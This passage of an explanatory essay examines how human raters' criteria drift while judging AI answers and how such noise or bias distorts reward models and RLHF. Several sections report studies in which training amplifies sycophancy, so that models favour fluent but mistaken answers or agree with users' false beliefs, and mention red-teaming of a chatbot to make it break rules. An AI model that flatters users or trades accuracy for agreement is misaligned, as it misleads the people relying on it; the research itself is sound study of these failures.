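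All the groups wrote about as many criteria in the second stage as in the first, but the researchers had asked for refinements and additions, so this doesn't show that the first lists were poor. What the groups added is more informative than how many they added. The table gives the average number of criteria the dietitians wrote on some of the topics.

| Topic | Before seeing answers | Refined or added afterwards |
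|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Personalization | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The dietitians started with what they knew about nutrition and thought about presentation only when they had answers to read. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the answers may have narrowed participants' attention, which could explain why they wrote less about some topics in the second stage. But the second column counts only new or revised criteria, so the dietitians may instead have had little to add about follow-up questions.

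Some added criteria look like real learning. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion ruling both out. Another objected to an answer that called a cereal's added sugar "likely high", and specified that the answer should call the amount "high" when it exceeds 20% of the recommended daily value. Both used knowledge they already had, but they needed to see the mistake to think of the rule.

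Other added criteria copied features of the answers. After reading an answer that began by saying a product was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. Experts also asked for bulleted lists and encouragement after reading answers that had them. As a result, the criteria of experts, lay people and models became more alike.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A dietitian who asks for bullet points may have discovered that they make advice easier to follow. But the same dietitian might have asked for tables if the three answers had used them.

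The study can't settle this, because everyone in a field saw the same answers to each prompt. Researchers would need to assign different formats at random and include a group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking about the prompt without seeing any answers, since people may come up with more criteria given more time. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether the later criteria produced more reliable scores.

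The models were worse at spotting what was missing or wrong, and their new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained. In one case, a model's criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term. The researchers used models from 2024 and a single simple instruction, so this is weak evidence about the models that write rubrics now.

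### Preferences that people build when asked

Psychologists have a broader explanation for why criteria change during a judgment. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often build their preferences when someone asks for them, rather than recalling ones they already have. He compares these preferences to the pitches of a baseball umpire who says that they are nothing until he calls them.

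The main evidence comes from asking people for the same preference in two ways. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often.

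When people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic explains that a price is an amount of money, so setting one draws attention to how much a bet could win, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. The question people are asked therefore changes how much weight they give to the prize and to the chance of winning it, even if nobody wants a particular bet to come out ahead.

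These reversals persisted when economists tried to eliminate them with larger stakes and clearer explanations. They disappeared only in markets where people made the decision repeatedly, got feedback, and were harshly penalized for inconsistency.

People also rely more on the most important attribute when they choose than when they have to work out an exact trade-off. In one problem, 67% chose a road safety program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people filled in a missing number to make the two programs equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. If this carries over to rating AI answers, raters might give accuracy more weight when choosing between two answers than when scoring them, without being biased towards either answer. These experiments involved bets and public programs, so they don't show that raters do this.

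In their book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. According to Slovic's earlier article of the same title, one way to do this is to add a new attribute in order to bolster one option. A rater who adds safety to the criteria because it helps answer A would be doing this.

But a preference isn't false just because someone has built it. A rater who has never compared two answers about mould has no earlier preference to misreport. They can build one carefully, by thinking about what a person with mouldy tiles needs, or carelessly, by choosing the answer with the friendlier opening. Slovic argues that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people derive them thoughtfully. He also quotes a proposal that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists" uncovering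 values but as architects helping people build them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that constructed preferences carry a partial signal, because they reveal some of what matters to a rater, but may not hold in other contexts. Non-attitudes, answers from people with no real preference, carry no signal.

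They found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where a person had rated an identical exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The non-attitudes included a chatbot's reply to "Hello" that one person rated 10, 50 and 100. In one of the constructed preferences, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have first thought the answer balanced and later thought it evasive, and both views are reasonable.

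These numbers don't measure how common constructed preferences are, because Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at ratings that had changed. They also sorted cases into the two categories by the content of the exchange, counting a case as a non-attitude if the exchange gave people nothing to have a preference about. So we can't tell from the classification what the raters were thinking.

Constructed preferences are harder to defend when they depend on something irrelevant, such as wording. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. The second wording may have hidden the danger from someone who didn't know the technical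 terms, but it is unlikely to have improved their understanding of harm.

### Learning or lowering the bar

In Shankar and colleagues' study, participants who changed their rule from "all" entities being proper nouns to "most" could well have been learning. The standard prompt asked only for well-known entities in a knowledge base like Wikipedia, which also has articles on common nouns such as "coffee". Participants who saw a sensible exception might have realized that their rule was stricter than the task required. But they might also have got used to seeing failures and relaxed the rule because so many outputs broke it.

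The mirrored-pair test checks whether raters keep a new criterion when it no longer helps the answer they favour, but it can't fully separate these explanations. Suppose a participant likes well-written descriptions. Researchers could show them a well-written output and a badly written one, each with two proper nouns out of three. If the participant accepts the exception only in the well-written output, they are bending the rule for an output they like. If they accept it in both, they may have learned that exceptions are harmless, or they may have lowered their standards for every output.

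Researchers could tell these two apart by varying how often the outputs fail. Two groups of participants would see the same few kinds of exception, so they could learn equally well whether such exceptions matter. One group would see them rarely and the other constantly. If only the second group relaxed the rule, the number of failures would probably be the reason.

Relaxing a rule because nearly every output breaks it might be sensible for some purposes, since such a rule is of little use for picking the best output. But a developer deciding whether a product is ready for customers shouldn't relax a necessary rule for that reason.

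A rater who lowers the bar for every output hasn't learned what matters and isn't favouring a particular output, so the change is neither refinement nor rationalization. It can still change a preference label. Suppose output A has all three proper nouns, while B has two of them and better descriptions. Only A passes a rule that requires all three, but both pass if the rater relaxes the rule to two, and the rater can then prefer B for its descriptions.

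### Signs of refinement

Raters may misremember their earlier criteria, as Holyoak and Simon's students misremembered their earlier opinions. Researchers can therefore learn more from watching how raters use a new criterion than from asking them about it. A rater who adds safety after reading the bleach warning should be willing to go back and check earlier answers for missing warnings. Several participants in Shankar and colleagues' study went back and changed their grades. *Who's Keeping Score?*, a 2026 paper on a scoring tool, likewise argues that criteria must combine into rules that account for every input.

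A change in criteria is more convincing as learning if it sometimes leads the rater to reverse an earlier choice, since a criterion invented to defend that choice shouldn't favor the other answer. But people also reverse choices for no clear reason, as some raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when they judged pairs again three days later.

Researchers should therefore look at which choices change. Suppose a rater who has adopted the safety criterion judges 60 old pairs again, and in 12 of them only the originally rejected answer had a necessary warning. If the rater reverses 6 of those 12 choices (50%) but only 8 of the other 48 (17%), the new criterion would be a likely explanation, unless those 12 pairs had been closer calls to begin with.

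A refined criterion should also carry over to new prompts where it is relevant. A rater who has begun to consider safety should consider it again when someone asks about combining medicines, even if the rater prefers the answer without a warning. *Evalet* (2025) describes a similar check on criteria for AI judges. Participants revised the criteria to correct mistakes in a model's evaluations, and the researchers then tested the revised criteria on other outputs with the same problems. Because the researchers picked only outputs with known problems, they couldn't tell whether the revisions also made correct evaluations wrong.

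Time can also help distinguish criteria that raters learn from criteria they change to fit a preference. Simon et al. (2008) found that changes in people's preferences during a decision had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If a rater still uses a criterion after a break, they are less likely to have adopted it just to fit one decision, although a bad habit can last just as long.

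Raters may also be unable to put a good criterion into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher et al., 2026) cites research in which experts agreed in their judgments but couldn't state the criteria they shared. If a rater's choices follow a consistent pattern across new pairs, a vague explanation doesn't show that they were rationalizing.

People sometimes get better evidence of an answer's quality by acting on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people used chatbots over two weeks and rated answers twice, on average 44 hours apart. Some changed their ratings after running the code or trying the recipe they had received. Paid raters usually can't learn this way because they don't go on to use the answers they rate.

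Without that kind of feedback, experience may make raters more confident without making them more accurate. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily better at applying them. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to judge credibility by the number of references rather than by whether they were genuine or relevant. A rater could reverse their choices on old pairs because of that rule and use it on new prompts for months, and only someone who checked the references would notice the mistake.

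## What shifting criteria do to a reward model

A change in a rater's criteria affects a reward model only if it changes the data that developers train the model on. Invented reasons, scores biased by an existing preference, and changes in how much each criterion counts affect different parts of the recorded feedback, so they damage different reward models.

An invented reason doesn't affect a reward model trained only on labels, but it can mislead developers who use the reasons. They might read several hundred justifications, notice that raters often praise practical tips, and write a rubric that rewards such tips. If the raters had actually preferred those answers for their friendly openings, an AI judge applying the rubric would favour answers the raters might not have liked.

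Developers can instead infer criteria from the labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed a language model ten labelled comparisons at a time and had it propose features that might explain the choices. The researchers merged duplicates, which left a rubric of 12 features in one experiment, and used the labels to learn a weight for each. These explanations also came after the fact, but the researchers tested them on people whose labels had played no part in the rubric. The resulting model predicted 72.8% of those people's clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without the rubric. A criterion that predicts new choices is useful in a reward model even if no rater had it in mind.

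Scores skewed by raters' existing preferences harm reward models that learn to predict separate qualities. Suppose raters who enjoy a friendly tone regularly add a point or two to the accuracy scores of friendly answers. A model trained on these scores will overrate the accuracy of friendly answers, so a developer who doubles the weight on accuracy to get more truthful answers will also get friendlier ones. A reward model trained on preference labels avoids this problem, unless the developers calculated the labels from the scores. But the same liking for friendliness may have decided the labels too.

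A change in how a rater weighs criteria can affect the labels if it happens before the rater chooses an answer. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 on one pair and 0.55 on the next may pick the more accurate answer the first time and the clearer one the second time, even if both pairs offer the same trade-off. The reward model is trained on both labels without any information about the change in weights. How much this matters depends on whether the changes consistently favour the same kind of answer.

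### Flips in both directions

If a rater prefers whichever answer appears on the left and the software shuffles the positions, that preference will help the worse answer as often as the better one. If the rater changes how much each criterion counts to fit that preference, the result will look like random error.

Let p be the share of raters who would prefer A to B without any such error, and let e be the chance that a label comes out reversed. A then receives the labels of raters who prefer it and don't flip, plus those of raters who prefer B and do:

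p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e = p(1 - 2e) + e

If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and a fifth of all labels flip, A keeps 80% of its own labels and gains 20% of B's, so its share falls to 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their shares of the labels, so the gap shrinks from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. A still scores higher at any flip rate e below 50%, because flipping multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, which stays positive. With a fifth of labels flipped, developers would need roughly three times as many labels to be equally sure that A is ahead.

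Random label flips remove some information about how much better one answer is than another. With a flip rate of 20%, an answer that every rater prefers gets only 80% of the labels. The reward model would give it the same lead as an answer preferred four to one without flips, so a disastrous error might lower an answer's reward little more than a minor fault would.

If developers know the flip rate, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and divides the result by 1 - 2e, where e is the flip rate. It puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. At 50%, the labels are pure noise and the correction would divide by zero. The method also assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, but changes in a rater's weights can reverse only some pairs,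 mostly close ones.

### Shifts that favour one kind of answer

Now suppose the leaning comes from the answers themselves. A plain answer is factually correct, while a fluent one contains an error. By their usual criteria, 70% of raters would choose the plain answer. But half of those raters come to prefer the fluent answer early on and decide that its error hardly matters, and nobody shifts their criteria the other way. The plain answer then gets 35% of the labels, and the reward model scores it 0.62 below the fluent answer instead of 0.85 above.

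If a share p of raters would have preferred the better answer and a share f of them switch, that answer gets p(1 - f) of the labels and loses its lead once f exceeds 1 - 1/(2p). A switch by 29% of them is enough when p is 70%, and 38% is enough when p is 80%.

More labels only make the wrong figure of 35% more precise. Taking the majority verdict of three raters makes the error worse, because with the one-directional shift it would lower the better answer's chance of winning from 35% to 28%. If the flips were random, the same vote would raise that chance from 68% to 76%. The reward model can also learn this pattern and apply it to new answers, since fluent answers share features, unlike randomly flipped pairs.

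The damage to the reward model therefore depends more on what caused raters' initial preferences than on whether they rationalize them. If raters prefer an answer because of its position, shuffling the answers turns the errors into noise. If they prefer it for its fluency, length or confident tone, most raters may favor the same kind of answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, but this hypothesis is still untested.

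There is some evidence that raters excuse errors. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four benchmarks in which people had judged whether summaries were faithful to a source document. Under a strict rule, a single unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. Five language models judged each sentence, and people's verdicts followed the average of those judgments more closely than the strict rule. A manual check confirmed that many summaries that people had passed contained real errors. However, the raters may have missed the errors rather than excused them, and they were judging single summaries, not choosing between two answers.

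*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters tend to choose longer answers and answers that match the user's beliefs. Picking the longer answer matched about 57% of human labels in two datasets, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Reward models and AI judges can have similar biases. Those tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time.

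None of this shows that raters change their criteria. A rater who has always liked long answers will choose them as reliably as one who decides for each pair that thoroughness matters most, so the reward model learns to favour length in both cases.

A simulation in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared random and systematic errors in the ratings used to train a model that combines AI judges' scores. The model still explained more than half of the variation in ratings when 30% of them contained random noise, but it explained less than 40% when half contained systematic errors. The comparison is loose because the shares of corrupted ratings differ. The result also applies more to scores than to preference labels, since a rater who adds two points to every answer still prefers the same ones.

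### What training does with a small bias

A language model trained on a biased reward can become more biased than the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for raters who favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developers push for high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

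Suppose a model originally gives the fluent, mistaken answer 20% of the time and the plain, correct one 80% of the time. With the reward gap of 0.62 from the example above, training with β = 1 raises the share of mistaken answers to 32%, and training with β = 3 raises it to 62%. The share is higher in the second case because the developers optimized harder, with the same rater bias.

If the model almost never gives the mistaken answer to begin with, the same reward gap will barely change its behaviour. But in their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and that the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

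### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. (The same paper reports the experiment in which raters missed most swaps of their chosen answers.) Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu then tested the models on 8,552 pairs whose labels were unchanged.

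The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen answers above the rejected ones. DeBERTa's margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's when about 33% were. Accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks the same way as the label, changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%, and it reached chance level only at 50%.

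Wu treats the steady accuracy as a warning, because developers who monitor only accuracy would miss the corruption. But steady accuracy is roughly what we should expect from random flips. The gap between two answers' scores halves when about 22% of labels are flipped if four in five raters prefer one answer, and at 15% if 19 in 20 do, but the same answer still scores higher. The models also became less confident without becoming confidently wrong. To that extent, the experiment shows how robust reward models are to random error.

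Reward models don't cope perfectly with label errors. With 30% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, although some difference between two trained models is normal. The correlation between its scores and answer length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Random label errors may therefore make a reward model more dependent on superficial features, even though the errors don't favour long answers.

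In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising because the Bradley-Terry formula heavily penalizes each large-margin pair with a reversed label. Wu's explanation is that small-margin pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns.

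Wu reversed every label in the targeted group of close pairs, and only raters with a strong shared bias would produce labels like that. A rater who can't decide between two close answers would at worst choose at random, which gives the reward model no information about the pair rather than consistently wrong information. This result may therefore overstate the danger of shifting criteria, even though close pairs are the ones that a small change in weights can reverse.

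Wu also measured the effect on the answers users would see. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection. Wu then scored the selected answers with a "gold" reward model trained on the original labels. Selection by an uncorrupted model improved the gold score by 0.335. When half the training labels were reversed, the gain was effectively zero, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

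We would expect a gain of zero from labels that are no better than coin tosses. The gold judge is a weaker part of the test, because it was trained on the same human labels as the models it judged. If HH-RLHF's raters excused errors in fluent answers, the gold judge would also score those answers too highly, and selecting them would count as an improvement. The experiment can measure the effect of the flips Wu added, but not the effect of any bias already in the labels.

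Wu imposed all these flips and didn't observe them in raters, so the results can't show how many real labels are wrong.

### How often raters repeat their own choices

The most direct way to estimate real flip rates is to have raters judge the same pairs twice. If each rater has a fixed preference and labels flip independently, the 68.0% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. The rate would be about 15% for pairs where the rater first called one answer "much better", and 29% for "slightly better". These are probably overestimates, since a rater could also move to "about the same" without reversing the preference.

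*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found similar inconsistency in judgments of machine translations. Fourteen students compared pairs of translations and 16 others scored single translations from 1 to 5, with some items appearing twice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, students' agreement with their own earlier judgments averaged 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement between students was lower, at 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for scores.

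Students reported that one of the main difficulties with scoring was how to weigh different types of error against each other, so their weights may have varied from one translation to the next. Students who were more consistent with themselves also agreed more with one another. Among those who compared pairs, keeping only the five most consistent raised agreement from 0.24 to 0.39, so some of the disagreement between people probably comes from inconsistency within each person.

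Repeat judgments are fairly cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would add about $250. But repeats mainly detect random error. A rater who always excuses mistakes in fluent answers will give the same wrong label twice and appear reliable.

Agreement between different people is even harder to turn into a flip rate. Wu estimates that 10–15% of HH-RLHF's labels were already noise, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. That estimate looks low, because if each comparison had one right answer and both groups flipped labels equally often, 63% agreement would imply a flip rate of almost 25%. But two people can also disagree because they want different things from an answer, in which case neither label is an error.

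### Disagreements that aren't noise

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at why raters disagreed in two datasets with several labels per pair, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Raters favoured opposite answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, leaving aside pairs with only slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted what might have divided the raters. The table gives the most relevant causes, and a pair could have more than one.

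| Possible cause of the disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 44% | 38% |
| Formatting | 32% | 20% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 22% | 20% |
| Taste in creative writing | 22% | 14% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% | 14% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. One rater may consistently prefer brief answers and another detailed ones, without either changing their criteria. But the researchers inferred these causes from the answers, and agreed only moderately with each other about them. A rater who started valuing detail to justify an answer they already preferred would look the same in this analysis as one who always values detail.

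Standard reward models handle these disagreements poorly. When raters agreed on which of two answers was better, a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores scored the answers 1.57 points apart on average. The average gap was still 1.22 points when raters disagreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to satisfy one group of raters as if everyone shared that group's preferences.

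Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. These were better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. They could help developers find pairs where the choice of criteria matters, but not identify raters who had changed their criteria to suit an answer.

### Removing inconsistent raters

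If shifting criteria make labels unreliable, developers might want to drop the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this would affect the harm ratings in PluriHarms, for which 100 people rated single prompts from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between two answers.

The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores to get an inconsistency ratio. Suppose a rater's scores have a variance of 300 for self-harm prompts and an average variance of 600 for random sets. The ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the rater treats self-harm prompts as a group. A ratio near 1 means that we can predict little about the rater's scores from the theme.

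The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13.19 points as the shift caused by filtering.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To simulate a small labelling project, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of the effect therefore comes from simply changing which raters are used, not from removing bad data.

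Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it won't average out like random noise. Removing the lenient raters would make the labels more accurate if they were careless or had no real opinion, but they may hold a different view of harm. Prompts on the same theme aren't equally dangerous, and a person who judges each request on its details will give more varied scores than one who treats the whole subject as off limits. The first person would look less reliable on the inconsistency ratio, and filtering out such raters would remove a more permissive standard from the data.

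The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted their inconsistency, so filtering is less likely to silence an identifiable social group. But people can share a view of harm without sharing any of those traits. A better test would be to show the lenient raters the same prompts again after a few days. If they gave the same low scores, they would have a stable opinion that others don't share. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

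A filter based on repeated judgments can also penalize raters for learning. A rater who starts to consider safety halfway through a job will judge some of the earlier pairs differently the second time, and may look as unreliable as someone clicking at random. But if the developer keeps all of that rater's labels, the reward model will learn from a mixture of the old and new standards. A developer who knew when the criteria changed could ask the rater to redo the earlier pairs, but the usual record of chosen and rejected answers doesn't show when that happened.

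## Fixing the rubric before raters see the answers

If raters change their criteria to suit an answer they already like, one remedy is to have them set the criteria before they read any answers. This is called precommitment, whether raters state their own criteria or accept someone else's. In the bathroom-mould example, a rater might read only the user's question and then write down weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity. The rater may still prefer Answer A for its friendly opening, but A loses 6.9 to 7.4 under the recorded weights.

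Precommitment works because the rater doesn't yet know which answer a criterion will help. This stops a rater from fitting the criteria to a particular pair of answers, but it doesn't remove a general preference. A rater who always likes long answers can still rank thoroughness first, knowing it will probably favour them.

The psychological experiments mostly tested people who stated their own criteria. People may stick to criteria they stated themselves partly to avoid looking inconsistent. AI developers more often give raters a finished list, if they give them one at all, and raters may feel less bound by criteria somebody else wrote.

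### Ways around a fixed rubric

Even with the weights fixed, a halo effect could raise A's accuracy score by the one point it needs to win.

The rater could also reinterpret a criterion. Suppose they decide that A's wrong detail is really loose wording, so they raise A's accuracy score from 6 to 8 and lower its clarity score from 9 to 7. Although they added and removed the same number of points, A's total rises from 6.9 to 7.7 because the fault now counts against clarity, which has the smaller weight.

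A rater could also ignore the rubric. The HelpSteer2 form doesn't calculate the preference from the scores, so a rater can score B higher on everything important and still choose A. Developers could prevent this by having software apply the weights and pick the winner. But a rater who disliked the result would then have a reason to falsify the scores, because changing them would be the only way to change the result. Sadler's university teachers changed their scores when the total didn't give the grade they wanted.

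Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study discovered some of their criteria only by grading, so a rubric written before grading may be incomplete even if raters follow it faithfully.

### Committing to hiring criteria

The best-known test of precommitment is the third experiment in Uhlmann and Cohen's 2005 hiring paper, whose police chief experiment later failed to replicate. Some of the 117 participants committed to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender. Men who made no commitment rated the male applicant 1.53 points higher than the female applicant (6.06 against 4.53). Men who had committed rated the female applicant 0.24 points higher (5.31 against 5.07).

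The statistical support for this is weak. The key test was whether commitment changed the gap between the two applicants differently for male and female evaluators. Its p-value was 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Splitting the 117 evaluators by their own gender, the applicant's gender and commitment leaves about 15 people in each of eight groups.

If the true effect is the size Uhlmann and Cohen found, another experiment as large as theirs would fail to reach significance nearly half the time. An experiment would need about 220 people to have an 80% chance of reaching it. The true effect is probably smaller, because small experiments that only just reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

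The 2020 replication by Tierney and colleagues combined materials from the first experiment in the 2005 paper with materials from a 2007 experiment. Their article describes no condition in which evaluators committed to criteria first, so it provides little evidence about the effect of commitment. Repeating the commitment experiment today might be uninformative, because men in the replication slightly favoured the woman and commitment would have had no bias against her to remove.

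### Committing before the results are in

In the doctoral dissertation *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) tested commitment in a longer series of experiments, most of which used a difficult anagram task. In Studies 1a and 1b, participants reported a prediction of their own performance either before or after doing the task. Those who predicted beforehand were further from their results and changed their opinion of their verbal ability more. Those who answered afterwards seem to have given "predictions" that fitted their results. Raters might do the same if asked, after a comparison, which criteria they had meant to use.

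The next four studies tested explanations for this effect. In Study 2, commitment changed beliefs most among people who directly tested their own predictions. In Study 3, how much people changed their beliefs was related to how valid they thought the task was. This suggests that even someone who has committed and then does badly can avoid changing their beliefs by deciding that anagrams don't measure verbal ability. Study 4 found that the effect didn't seem to come from people misremembering their first ratings of their ability. Study 5 traced it to the larger gap between prediction and result. Commitment seems to have worked by making it harder for people to avoid being surprised.

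Study 6 is the closest to rating AI answers, because participants committed to a standard of evidence. Ebersole reused the materials from the childcare experiment and asked some participants whether random assignment or statistical matching was the more valid method before they learned what studies using each method had found. Participants who weren't asked first rejected the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs about child care. Among those who were, prior beliefs didn't predict how they judged the evidence, and they changed those beliefs more in response to the studies.

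Since Tierney and colleagues found no influence of hopes in these data, the study can't show whether commitment would also restrain wishful thinking.

The result is still encouraging for AI preference data, since a paid rater is more likely to expect good answers to look a certain way than to hope a particular answer wins. It is also stronger evidence than the hiring experiment, because the sample was large and Ebersole had preregistered the prediction about commitment.

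It is less clear how completely commitment worked. Tierney and colleagues write in one place that it "eliminated" the influence of prior beliefs and in another that it "attenuated" it. Some influence may have remained but been too weak to detect. The commitment was also unusually specific, because participants picked one of two named methods and then judged studies that used those methods. A rater who commits to "clarity" makes a much vaguer commitment, and has to apply it to answers that could be unclear in many different ways.

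### Promises about hypothetical facts

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, found a case where commitment made little difference, a kind of result that Ebersole's summary doesn't mention. They surveyed 2,000 people from Prolific, the website that also supplied Wu's raters. Each person answered questions on five of nine mostly political issues.

For each issue, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. On climate change, for example, the first group gave their opinions. The second group did so after learning that, according to NASA, 19 of the past 20 years were the hottest on record. The third group said what they would think if they learned this, without being told whether it was true. Across the nine issues, the third group said such facts would change their opinions noticeably, but the second group's opinions were statistically indistinguishable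 from the first group's. The gap between predicted and actual change appeared mainly when the fact was unwelcome to people's political side.

At the end of the survey, the third group learned the true facts and gave their real opinions on two questions per issue, only one of which they had already answered hypothetically. For climate change, one question was whether it is happening, and the other was whether the government should take strong action against it even if it is costly. On the question they had already answered, people mostly did what they had said they would. On the other question, they fell short almost as much as people who had made no commitment.

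A week later, much of the bias had returned even on the first question, though it still seemed weaker than on the second. The difference was statistically significant under one of the two ways Lilley and Wheaton scored the answers.

The way the researchers asked may explain some of the gap between what people promised and what they did. The third group considered three values of the same number on successive pages, which could have suggested that their opinion ought to change with it. If so, people exaggerated how open-minded they would be. This wouldn't easily explain why unwelcome facts produced the larger gap, or why commitment helped with one question but not a neighbouring question.

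A similar problem could arise in a rubric with several related criteria. A rater who has promised to put accuracy first might give B the higher accuracy score and then decide that A is more complete. A promise made when the rater started the job might also lose its effect within days, so developers might need to ask for it again before each session or prompt. On the other hand, a question about mould doesn't engage loyalties the way political facts do, and raters may find it easier to keep their promise when they care less about the outcome.

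### Judging one rule at a time

One way to limit reweighting is to have raters judge specific rules instead of giving an overall verdict. DeepMind tried this with Sparrow, a chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The researchers broke good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not insulting the user. Raters tried to get the chatbot to break a particular rule, then judged whether it had. The researchers trained one model on these judgments to predict rule violations, and separate reward models on ordinary preferences between answers.

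In the rule-by-rule part, raters judge one rule at a time and the developers decide how to combine the judgments, so raters have no weights to change. But they still have to interpret each rule, and someone who has spent several messages trying to provoke a threat may be quicker to see one in an ambiguous reply.

After training, Sparrow broke a rule 8% of the time when people tried to trick it into doing so. This figure measures the chatbot's behavior, so it doesn't show whether the raters applied the rules more faithfully than they would have applied a general idea of a good answer.

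OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has different judges write the criteria and apply them. For this test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points, so the language model that checks which criteria an answer meets can't change their weights to suit the answer. But because people don't do the final scoring, *HealthBench* doesn't show how well human raters would stick to criteria like these.

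### Training raters to follow a stated rule

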